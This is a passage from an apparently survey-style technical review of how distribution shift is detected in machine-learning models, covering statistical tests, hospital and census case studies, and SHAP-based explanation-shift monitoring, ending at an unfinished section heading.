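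In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same biographies to predict people's professions. Gender was correlated with profession in their training data but unrelated to it in the test data. They fitted a regression to predict profession from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Then they read the features with the largest weights and set those related to gender to zero. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters. The last column shows how often gender could be predicted from the remaining features, where 50% is chance.

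| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy, worst group | Gender predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed biographies | 70.8% | 23.4% | 78.2% |
| Gender features set to zero | 81.5% | 69.8% | 50.3% |
| Gender features set to zero, classifier retrained | 96.9% | 91.5% | 50.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 95.7% | 90.5% | 50.0% |

The edited and retrained classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data. Several other methods came close, including an earlier one that finds important features by intervening on the model (96.0% overall and 90.3% for the worst group). The regression's main advantage is speed, since it took 107 seconds against 908, not counting the time people spent reading features.

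The researchers already knew that gender was the problem, so the experiment is stronger evidence about removing a cue than about discovering one. The same paper also offers some evidence of discovery. In GPT-2 small, an older language model, Yin and colleagues traced how features influenced one another while the model processed 8,551 sentences from a grammar dataset. A feature for words ending in "-self" depended on one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur together in the dataset's sentences. Researchers would probably not have thought to test for that connection. But Yin and colleagues selected the example because it was easy to interpret, so it doesn't show how many other connections someone examining the model would miss.

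*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that could make the reading more systematic. For each feature, it shows the passages that activate the feature next to a table of the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions on those passages. A user can then start with the features that accompany the most errors, but this can miss a spurious cue that still works in the available data, because the cue won't produce errors there.

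## Statistical tests for shift: digit images and hospital records

Reading curves or features takes a person's time, so a hospital can't do it for every new batch of data. A two-sample test can run automatically. It compares a source sample with a target sample and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. Most of these tests need only inputs from the target, so they can flag a possible shift months before outcomes arrive.

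*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) divides testing for shift into three choices: how to represent the data, how to compare the samples, and how to combine the results if there are several tests.

### Comparing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares a single measurement, such as age. Its statistic is

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of source values at or below z, and F_q(z) is the corresponding share of target values. If 30% of source patients and 45% of target patients are 60 or younger, and the gap is no larger at any other age, Z is 0.15.

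For a continuous measurement, Z is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. This threshold is about 0.19 with 100 patients in each sample, but only about 0.006 with 100,000 in each, so a significant difference may be far too small to matter.

In the blood-test example from the first section, half of the patients at the first hospital tested positive. At the second hospital the share was 20% under covariate shift, 37.5% under label shift and 50% with the reversed coding, so Z is 0.3, 0.125 and 0. With 1,000 patients at each hospital, the statistical test would detect the first two shifts but miss the third, the only one that reversed the model's ranking.

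Testing many inputs creates false alarms. If a hospital tests 48 unrelated inputs at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^48, or 91%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so it flags an input only if its p-value is below about 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% at most, but it makes small shifts harder to detect. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the inputs it flags.

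### Comparing all the inputs together

Suppose a database fault gives each patient somebody else's weight. The distributions of height and weight each stay the same, so separate KS tests do not detect the error, even though many short patients are now recorded with the weights of tall ones. Detecting it requires a test of both inputs together.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such test. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are:

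k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

The kernel is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between cases. The test then compares average similarities:

MMD² = (average k within the source) + (average k within the target) − 2 × (average k between source and target)

If both samples come from the same distribution, a source case is on average as similar to a target case as it is to another source case, so the terms in MMD² cancel. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each sample and 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. To get a p-value, the program repeatedly shuffles which cases count as source and target, and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD² at least as large as the original.

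MMD compares every pair of cases, so it becomes slow for large samples. It also loses power when there are many inputs.

### Using a classifier to simplify the data

An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so testers usually reduce it to a few numbers first. One way is to run it through an existing classifier. A digit classifier gives ten probabilities for each image, one per digit, called its softmax outputs. The tester then compares the source and target images with ten KS tests, one for each probability, each with a threshold of 0.005.

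The theory behind this method covers label shift, where only the frequencies of the classes change. The distribution of the outputs must then change too, provided that no class's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the other classes' patterns. Other kinds of shift may leave the outputs unchanged, because a classifier can discard the information that changed. This is why Wijaya and colleagues tested named concepts instead, and other researchers apply the same tests to a model's explanations.

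A domain classifier, like the network that recognized which hospital had taken a chest X-ray, can also provide a formal test:

1. Split the source cases and the target cases into halves.
2. Train a classifier on one half of each to tell source from target.
3. Count how many cases in the other halves it gets right.
4. Compare the count with guessing. If the samples are of equal size and there is no shift, the number correct out of N follows a binomial distribution with a probability of 0.5.

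With 200 held-out cases, for example, 115 correct answers are just enough for significance at the 5% level. The domain classifier can also show which target cases look least like the source. The drawback is that half of the data goes into training.

### Detection rates on small images

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of ten kinds of object. They created ten types of shift, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing some of the images in one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level for each number of target images.

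| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared test | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs worked best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Anyone who already has a classifier can use its outputs to detect shift. The domain classifier performed poorly with 100 images but improved with more.

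These averages hide large differences between shifts. With softmax outputs and 10,000 images, the method always detected strong noise but detected faint noise only 10% of the time. The method missed the removal of images of one class, a pure label shift, in 93% of tests with 100 images and 30% with 10,000. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also harder to detect. A new scanner in one hospital department could easily cause a shift of that kind.

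A more recent comparison also found that detection depends heavily on sample size and method. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested three open-source tools on others. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on the hardest collection. Tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the batches grew, but some methods needed far larger batches than others. Methods that judged one image at a time were much weaker, with false-positive rates of 83% to 88% at a 95% true-positive rate.

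### Real shifts that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers usually assume were split at random. The domain classifier's most distinctive test images included many 6s. On average, the training 6s lean slightly to the right, while the test 6s are more open and centered. A KS test on the pixels of the 6s gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The shift doesn't noticeably reduce the digit classifier's accuracy.

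The shift is more obvious in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The researchers used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the source and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the target. The tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier still recognized the objects. When the researchers pooled all the views and split them at random, the tests correctly found no shift.

They propose a check that uses a few labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The domain classifier picks out the target images that look least like the source, a person labels them, and the tester measures the model's accuracy on just those images. In their experiments, labeling between a hundredth and a thousandth of the sample was enough to approximate the model's accuracy on the target. This is a sensible use of a small number of labels, but it works less well for predicting deaths,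 because nobody can tell from a patient's record whether the patient will die next month.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, applied these tests to the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their neural network used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to predict each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose MMD on the model's outputs, which compares predicted risks rather than the inputs themselves.

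| Comparison | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Admissions from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals, used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used at community hospitals | No |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
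| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, the first wave and lockdown | Yes |

The results for hospital type depend on the direction of the shift, even though the difference between the two sets of patients is the same both ways. This is because the detector compares patients using a model trained at the source, and the two models respond to different features. The troponin result may have a similar explanation. A better test can change the recorded values without changing the predicted risks much, in which case the detector would not flag a shift. That could be an advantage, because a change that barely affects the model's predictions is less likely to matter.

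The COVID-19 result shows why the length of the monitoring period matters. The researchers could see the disruption only when they compared 14 days at a time, because averaging over the whole period hid it.

They then used the recorded outcomes to measure how the shifts affected the model's performance. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. When they moved the community-hospital model to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over but rose by 0.07 for younger ones. They examined many subgroups, some of them small, so individual results could be partly due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that several of the detected shifts were harmful. The detector did not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones by itself, since they needed the outcomes to tell which were harmful.

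Finally, they simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. The best settings used the most recent 60 days of data, and training for too long made the model forget older patterns.

The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that retraining raised the AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. But that model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups, so the 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using data from the same period they used to measure the benefit, which would make the benefit look larger.

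### Significant differences and large differences

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases: HiRID, from one Swiss hospital; MIMIC-IV, from one hospital in Boston; and eICU, from many American hospitals. For each stay, they calculated the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each of 48 measurements, and they ran KS tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Between 37% and 60% of the measurements differed significantly in all four summaries.

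They also calculated effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations and don't grow with the number of patients.

| Databases | Measurements that differed significantly in all four summaries | Measurements with an effect size of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss hospital and Boston | 18 | 18 |
| Swiss hospital and eICU | 19 | 16 |
| Boston and eICU | 29 | 7 |

The two American databases have the largest number of statistically significant differences but the fewest large ones. They are also the two largest databases, so the tests could detect smaller gaps between them. The choice of measures may also contribute, because a KS test responds to any change in the shape of a distribution, while the effect size reflects only a change in the average. Ranking pairs of hospitals by the number of significant tests would make the most similar pair appear the most different.

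Some of the large differences probably come from how the data were recorded. Values for band neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because laboratories report them differently. A KS test flags this difference in the same way as one caused by sicker patients.

The sepsis models performed worse on data from a different source. A network trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.676 at the Swiss hospital, where a locally trained one reached 0.748. A network trained at the Swiss hospital had an AUC of 0.610 on eICU, against 0.702 for a local one. But Tranchellini and colleagues did not test transfers between Boston and eICU, because they couldn't rule out that the two share patients. So the study can't show whether the 29 significant differences would have done any harm. They also didn't test for concept shift.

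### A change of diagnosis codes

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tried to link shifts directly to model performance. They split 239,246 Boston hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019 by year and measured how much the input distributions differed between years. They also trained a model on each year's data to predict deaths in the hospital, and tested it on every other year.

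Both analyses split the years into two groups. The inputs changed between 2014 and 2015, and the random forests' ability to find the patients who died changed between 2013 and 2014. The likely cause is the 2015 switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which replaced about 13,000 diagnosis codes with 68,000. The researchers had grouped the codes into broad chapters that exist in both editions, but that didn't remove the break. The break appears slightly early because the database hides exact dates, so each admission's year could be off by one.

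The researchers tested whether the two groupings were associated, and nearly all of the p-values were 0.02 or 0.03. These p-values overstate the evidence, because the test treats the 12 years as independent, while neighboring years resemble each other. If two series each broke once at a random point in 12 years, the breaks would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The change of codes is still a convincing explanation, since the models' inputs were mostly codes. But one event in one hospital can't show that input shift generally predicts worse performance.

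*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) has since put both kinds of analysis into a software library. One part measures the distance between batches of data on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The other trains a model on each batch and tests it on the rest, so it requires data with outcomes.

### What tests can find without outcomes

A test on inputs alone can't establish that P(y | x) has changed, as the reversed blood test and the albumin curves from Dresden and Boston showed.

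Some methods add an assumption to get more information from the inputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) first detects a shift with softmax outputs and MMD. It then estimates how common each disease is in the target data, reweights the source images to match, and tests again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes it to a change in prevalence.

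In the blood-test example, this could rule out one explanation. If 20% of patients at the second hospital test positive, a change in prevalence can't be the only cause, because a third of patients would test positive even if nobody had an infection. But if 37.5% test positive, either label shift or covariate shift would explain it exactly, as in the first section. Such coincidences should be rarer with images, which contain much more information than one yes-or-no test. Still, a good match shows only that a change in prevalence is a possible explanation. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that estimates based on the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously, so the choice between them matters.

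The problem is much easier with some labeled target data. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) provides separate tests for changes in the inputs, the outcomes, the inputs given the outcome, and the outcome given the inputs. In the reversed-coding version, only the last two tests would detect a shift. The tests use the same kind of statistic, so a user can compare the sizes of the shifts.

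Other recent methods estimate the harm a shift does to a model's performance instead of the shift itself. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the first model's errors and raises an alarm when the predicted errors increase. It needs no new outcomes, but the second model was trained on old ones, so its predictions could also be wrong if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine-generated labels with a small number of true ones. Its method calculates a lower bound on the model's average error since monitoring began, and raises an alarm only when that bound exceeds the original error by more than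 a chosen tolerance.

### Separating population changes from pipeline faults

An alarm also doesn't show why the inputs changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Suppose recorded listening time drops sharply. Customers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but the company should retrain the model in the first and repair the software in the second.

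The cause of the shift also determines how to estimate the model's current performance. One standard method, importance weighting, assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones and scores the model on their known outcomes. Another, optimal transport, assumes that the same kinds of people now have different recorded values, and matches each new record to an old outcome. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cancellations and false alarms.

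| What really happened | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A software fault set half the records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right. When the assumption is wrong, it does worse than assuming that nothing has happened.

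Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes:

1. Use the software's logs to find out what failed and how often. For example, the logs might show that age is missing for 60% of new customers.
2. Create the same fault in the old data by deleting age for a random 60% of customers and filling the gaps as the real system does.
3. Reweight the old customers so that they match the new ones on the inputs that the fault didn't affect.
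4. Run the model on the altered data and score it against the known outcomes.

Rerunning the test without the fault gives an estimate of how much a repair would help. For the streaming service with missing data, the method's estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method had the smallest error in most comparisons, but not all.

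In a 12-week simulation, the size of a fault was a poor indicator of how much it harmed the predictions. In week 6, the software failed to find the profiles of a substantial share of customers, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions. A less noticeable change in how the system recorded payments harmed them more. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would even have lowered the F1 score.

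The method depends on good logs and assumes that customers who match on the unaffected inputs still behave as they did before. Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults. In week 8, the cancellation rate nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply, but the method missed the drop. The researchers don't know the cause, but a concept shift would have had this effect.

Hospitals have the same problem, as the normal heart rates in the pneumonia data showed. Staff who know about a new recording rule can apply it to old records, but someone who sees only the numbers may not detect the rule.

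### Naming the differences with a transparent domain classifier

Domain classifiers are usually opaque, but if the classifier is a logistic regression or a GAM, its terms describe how the two sites differ. In the covariate-shift version of the blood-test example, 500 source patients and 200 target patients tested positive, while 500 source patients and 800 target patients tested negative. The odds that a patient comes from the target are therefore 0.4 after a positive result and 1.6 after a negative one. On the log-odds scale, the curve falls by 1.39 from negative to positive, so positive results are rarer at the second hospital. Importance weighting uses these same odds as its weights.

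For Dresden and Boston, such a model would probably have a large term for inspired oxygen, whose averages are far apart, and small terms for heart rate and albumin. It would identify a database field worth investigating, which an MMD value can't do. But when inputs are correlated, the model can split an effect among them in different ways, as happened in the recidivism models.

Medical statisticians already use logistic regressions of this kind, which they call membership models. In *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, Rysstad, Grotle and colleagues (2025) developed a model to predict absences of more than 90 days, using data from 934 Norwegians on sick leave, and tested it on 244 from another region. The membership model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, so they were very different. Yet the absence model did at least as well in the new region,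 with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.74 in the original group.

The published weights of the prediction model help to explain this. The groups differed most strikingly in fear avoidance, the tendency to avoid activity for fear of pain, which applied to 54% of the first group and 13% of the second. Their questionnaires measured it differently, so some of that gap may be artificial. But fear avoidance has a weight of only −0.10, so the whole gap changes the average prediction by 0.04 in log-odds. Typical sick leave in the previous year was 35 days in the first group and 73 in the second. At a weight of 0.006 per day, that difference changes the average prediction by about 0.23. With two transparent models, a reader can see what changed and how much the predictions depend on it.

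A high membership AUC is weak evidence that a model will fail. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, fitted membership models to 14 studies of patients with bleeding around the brain. The membership AUC was moderately high for most of the studies, including both the one where the prediction model did best (AUC 0.84) and the one where it did worst (0.52). The researchers recommend reading the membership and prediction AUCs together. If both are high, the model has worked on a really different group of patients.

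Both teams included the outcome among the membership model's inputs, but the reversed blood test shows that this isn't enough to make the model sensitive to concept shift.

| Patients | First hospital | Second hospital, reversed coding |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, infected | 300 | 100 |
| Positive test, not infected | 200 | 400 |
| Negative test, infected | 100 | 300 |
| Negative test, not infected | 400 | 200 |

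Each hospital has 500 positive tests and 400 infections, so neither test result nor infection status alone helps to tell the hospitals apart. A logistic regression with one weight for each would set both weights to zero and do no better than guessing. If the model also had a term for the pair, as an EBM can, it would identify the right hospital for 70% of patients. Its heat map would reveal the fault by showing that infected patients with a positive test mostly come from the first hospital and those with a negative test mostly come from the second.

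## Monitoring how a model's explanations change after deployment

In the Norwegian sick-leave study, a reader had to compare two models to find out what had changed and how much the predictions depended on it. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) combine these steps. They use SHAP values to split each prediction into one contribution per input, then test whether the contributions have the same distribution in the source and target data. An input that the model ignores should contribute nothing, so a change in that input shouldn't raise an alarm. The test doesn't require outcomes from the target data.

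### How the detector works

Suppose a model f has p inputs. For one case x, let v(T) be how far the expected prediction moves from its average once we know the inputs in the set T:

v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T] − E[f(X)]

The SHAP value of input j is

S_j(x) = Σ [|T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every set T of the other inputs. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before input j, which is always ½ when there are two inputs. The second bracket is the change from adding j to T. A case's SHAP values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], so two cases with different predictions can't have identical explanations.

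Let S(f, x) be the list of all p values for a case. Explanation shift occurs if S(f, x) has a different distribution in the target than in the source. To detect it, Mougan and colleagues do the following:

1. Train the model f on source data.
2. Compute SHAP values for target cases and for source cases that they held out of training.
3. Train a domain classifier on some of these lists to tell source from target.
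4. Measure its AUC on the rest. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no difference.
5. If the AUC is higher, read which contributions the classifier relies on. It is usually a logistic regression, so its weights show this.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The means of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 in the source data, and 0 and 1 in the target data.

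| | Source mean | Target mean |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of x1, which is x1 − 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution of x2, which is x2 − 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |

The predictions have the same distribution in both populations, so no test on them can detect the change. A classifier that gives the contributions weights of −1 and +1 can reach an AUC of 0.84. But a classifier that uses the raw inputs would do equally well, because the contributions in this example are the inputs minus constants.

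The contributions must be measured relative to the source averages. If the target's contributions were measured relative to the target averages, they would be x1 − 0 and x2 − 1, which both average zero, and the explanation shift would vanish. One example in the paper's appendix measures each population's contributions relative to its own averages, so the shift disappears.

### Exact and estimated contributions

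SHAP comes in two versions. The formula above is the observational version, which uses the known inputs to update expectations about the missing ones. The interventional version fills in the missing inputs from the source data without regard to the known ones. In a GAM without pairwise terms, adding input j to any set then changes the expected prediction by the same amount, so

S_j(x) = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

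In a generalized additive model (GAM) without interactions, an input's SHAP value is the height of its shape function after centering, so a program can look it up exactly. For a yes-or-no outcome, this applies to the log-odds. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a general version that also covers interactions, using an extension of SHAP that gives contributions to groups of inputs. When they ran a standard SHAP program on a GAM, its estimates fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

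In an opaque model, an input's contribution can depend on all the other inputs. With 28 inputs, as in the Dresden study, the formula includes about 134 million sets of other inputs for each input. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) presents a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, but neural networks generally require an approximation.

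Monitoring a GAM's contributions is therefore much like monitoring its inputs, except that it ignores changes the model doesn't respond to. The pneumonia model's age curve is flat up to 50, so a hospital could replace its 45-year-olds with 30-year-olds without changing any contribution from age. But each contribution depends on only one input, so testing the contributions one at a time can only detect changes that testing the inputs one at a time would also detect. Both would miss the database fault that mixed up patients' body weights, for example.

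### Tests on artificial data

Mougan and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data. In one experiment, the outcome was the product of two inputs plus noise, and the correlation between the inputs rose from 0 in the source data to 0.2 in the target data. With 50,000 cases in each sample, KS tests on the inputs showed no significant shift in either one (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while KS tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

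The difference is real, but a test on the predictions would also have detected this shift. Because the inputs average zero, interventional SHAP assigns each input half the product x1·x2 when the model is perfect. The two contributions therefore contain the same information as the prediction.

In a second experiment, an input unrelated to the outcome shifted by one standard deviation. A test on the inputs flagged the shift, but the predictions and explanations showed no change. This is the best case for monitoring explanations, because investigating the input test's alarm would have wasted time.

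A third experiment resembled the x1 + x2 example. One input ranged from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, and the two swapped ranges in the target data. The paper reports that the explanations changed and the predictions did not. That is odd for boosted trees, the reported model type in these experiments, because trees don't extrapolate. A model trained without x1 above 1 or x2 below 1 would predict about 2 for nearly every target case, while its source predictions would range from 1 to 3. The reported result would make more sense for a linear model.

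### Tests on census data

Mougan and colleagues also trained models to predict income from American census data on white people, then gradually added people from another racial group. They compared several methods by how closely each method's score correlated with the size of the shift. The table also includes an artificial test where the shift was a growing correlation between two inputs.

| Method | Artificial data | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
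|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, domain classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, domain classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, domain classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Order of the inputs' importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The explanation detector was the only method that scored at least 0.98 in all three columns, but its lead was small. On the census data, a plain KS test on the inputs did as well. On the artificial data, measuring the distance between the distributions of predictions came close. The domain classifier on inputs may have scored low because it was a weak baseline. If it was a logistic regression, like the explanation detector, it had no term for the pair of inputs and couldn't have detected a change in their correlation. The comparison also left out MMD, which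 tests all the inputs together.

These correlations measure whether a score rises steadily as the shift grows, not how reliably it detects a shift. A method whose score jumped to its maximum at the smallest shift would have a low correlation.

The detector's main advantage is that it describes the shift. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californians surveyed in 2014 and applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The model's explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico. For Puerto Rico, the contribution from place of birth changed most, with a score of 0.81 compared with 0.31 for the next input. For California, place of birth scored only 0.014.

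Such a description can cover only the model's inputs. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a detector that flagged place of birth would have provided a useful clue, but it couldn't have identified the missing variable, English proficiency.

The detector's results also depend on the model. They hardly changed in response to a new group when the model was a decision tree with one or two levels of splits, and changed more with deeper trees. This makes sense for monitoring one model, but two hospitals with different models can't compare their AUCs to see which has had the larger shift.

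### Alarms and actual harm

Explanations depend only on the model and its inputs. If the input distribution P(x) stays the same, so does the distribution of explanations, even if the outcomes change. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a pure concept shift or predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

In the blood-test example, the test result contributes either +0.90 or −0.90, and these contributions average zero at the first hospital. The table shows what a monitor would detect in each version of the second hospital.

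| Second hospital | Positive tests | Average contribution | The model's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 200 of 1,000 | −0.54 | Correct |
| Label shift | 375 of 1,000 | −0.22 | Three to five times too high |
| Reversed coding | 500 of 1,000 | 0 | Wrong way round |

The explanations change most under the only harmless shift, and the most harmful shift does not change them at all. Likewise, a monitor for the Boston model in Dresden would probably flag inspired oxygen but give little weight to albumin.

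A high AUC can also come from a change that hardly affects the predictions. Suppose f = x1 + 0.01·x2 and the mean of x2 rises by two standard deviations. The average prediction changes by only 0.02, but a classifier could separate the two sets of explanations with an AUC of 0.92 by giving x2's small contribution a large weight. Penalizing large weights would reduce this problem. Comparing the average contributions as well would show how little the predictions had changed.

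### Correlated inputs

The choice between the two versions of SHAP matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model computes f = x1 and ignores a second input, x2. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Interventional SHAP gives x2 a contribution of zero. Observational SHAP gives x2 a contribution of 0.45·x2, because knowing x2 helps to predict x1, and gives x1 the remaining x1 − 0.45·x2.

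Suppose a laboratory recalibrates its equipment, which adds 1 to every value of x2. The predictions stay the same, and so do the explanations from interventional SHAP. With observational SHAP, however, the average contributions become −0.45 for x1 and +0.45 for x2, so the detector would wrongly raise an alarm about an input that the model never uses.

Mougan and colleagues also argue that SHAP values can reveal a change in correlation even for a linear model. Their derivation works only if the program uses observational SHAP and re-estimates the correlations from the target data. With interventional SHAP, the contribution of input j is a_j(x_j − μ_j), where a_j is the input's weight and μ_j is its source mean. The distribution of each contribution therefore doesn't depend on the other inputs.

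In a comparison on four census tasks, the two versions performed almost identically. Their AUCs for telling Puerto Rico from California ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across tasks, and on each task the two agreed to about five decimal places. This is weak evidence that the choice of version doesn't matter, because both the model and the detector were linear. With a linear model, the two versions produce different weighted sums of the same inputs, and a linear detector can usually compensate for the difference. Boosted trees with strongly correlated inputs would be a harder test.

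### Attributing a change to subgroups

A bank whose model suddenly approves more loans will want to know which applicants account for the increase. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley formula for this, but applies it to the change in the average prediction instead of a single prediction. It divides that change among conditional probabilities, such as the proportion of employed applicants who earn under $50,000.

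Suppose a decision tree gives unemployed applicants a 10% chance of approval, employed applicants with low incomes 40%, and other employed applicants 80%. The proportion of applicants who are employed rises from 60% to 80%, and the proportion of employed applicants with low incomes falls from 50% to 30%. The average predicted chance of approval therefore rises from 40% to 56.4%. To work out how much each change contributed, the method changes one proportion at a time, in every order, and averages the effects of each change.

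| Order of changes | Effect of employment (points) | Effect of income (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment first | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| Income first | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| Average | 10.8 | 5.6 |

The two averages add up to the full 16.4 points. For a single decision tree, the splits always account for the whole change. For an ensemble, Bewley and colleagues analyze each tree separately, add an "unexplained" term for changes within the tree's groups, and keep the tree where this term is smallest. For a neural network, they grow a new tree designed to keep the unexplained term small.

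In one test, a forest of 100 trees predicted a malignancy rate 25.3 points lower for breast-cancer cases from after January 1989 than for cases from that month. Depending on the tree, between 0.4% and 31.2% of the change remained unexplained. The best tree attributed most of the change to an increase in cases with a low score for normal nucleoli, which are structures in the cell nucleus. The researchers note that the method can't show whether the tumors or the testing had changed.

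They also analyzed 250 shifts between American states and years, using trees with only eight groups. For every type of model, the trees left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average. That is impressive for such short explanations, but they had trained each model on data from both populations, whereas a deployed model usually hasn't been trained on data from the target population. The unexplained term can also be small because changes in different groups cancel out, and choosing the best of 100 trees makes this more likely. With a neural network, the new tree may split on an input that the network doesn't use but that correlates with one it does.

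Compared with the explanation-shift detector, ShapShift gives an answer in units a manager can use and identifies subgroups as well as inputs. But it explains only changes in the average prediction. In the x1 + x2 example, that average stays at 1, so someone watching only the average would have no reason to run ShapShift.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

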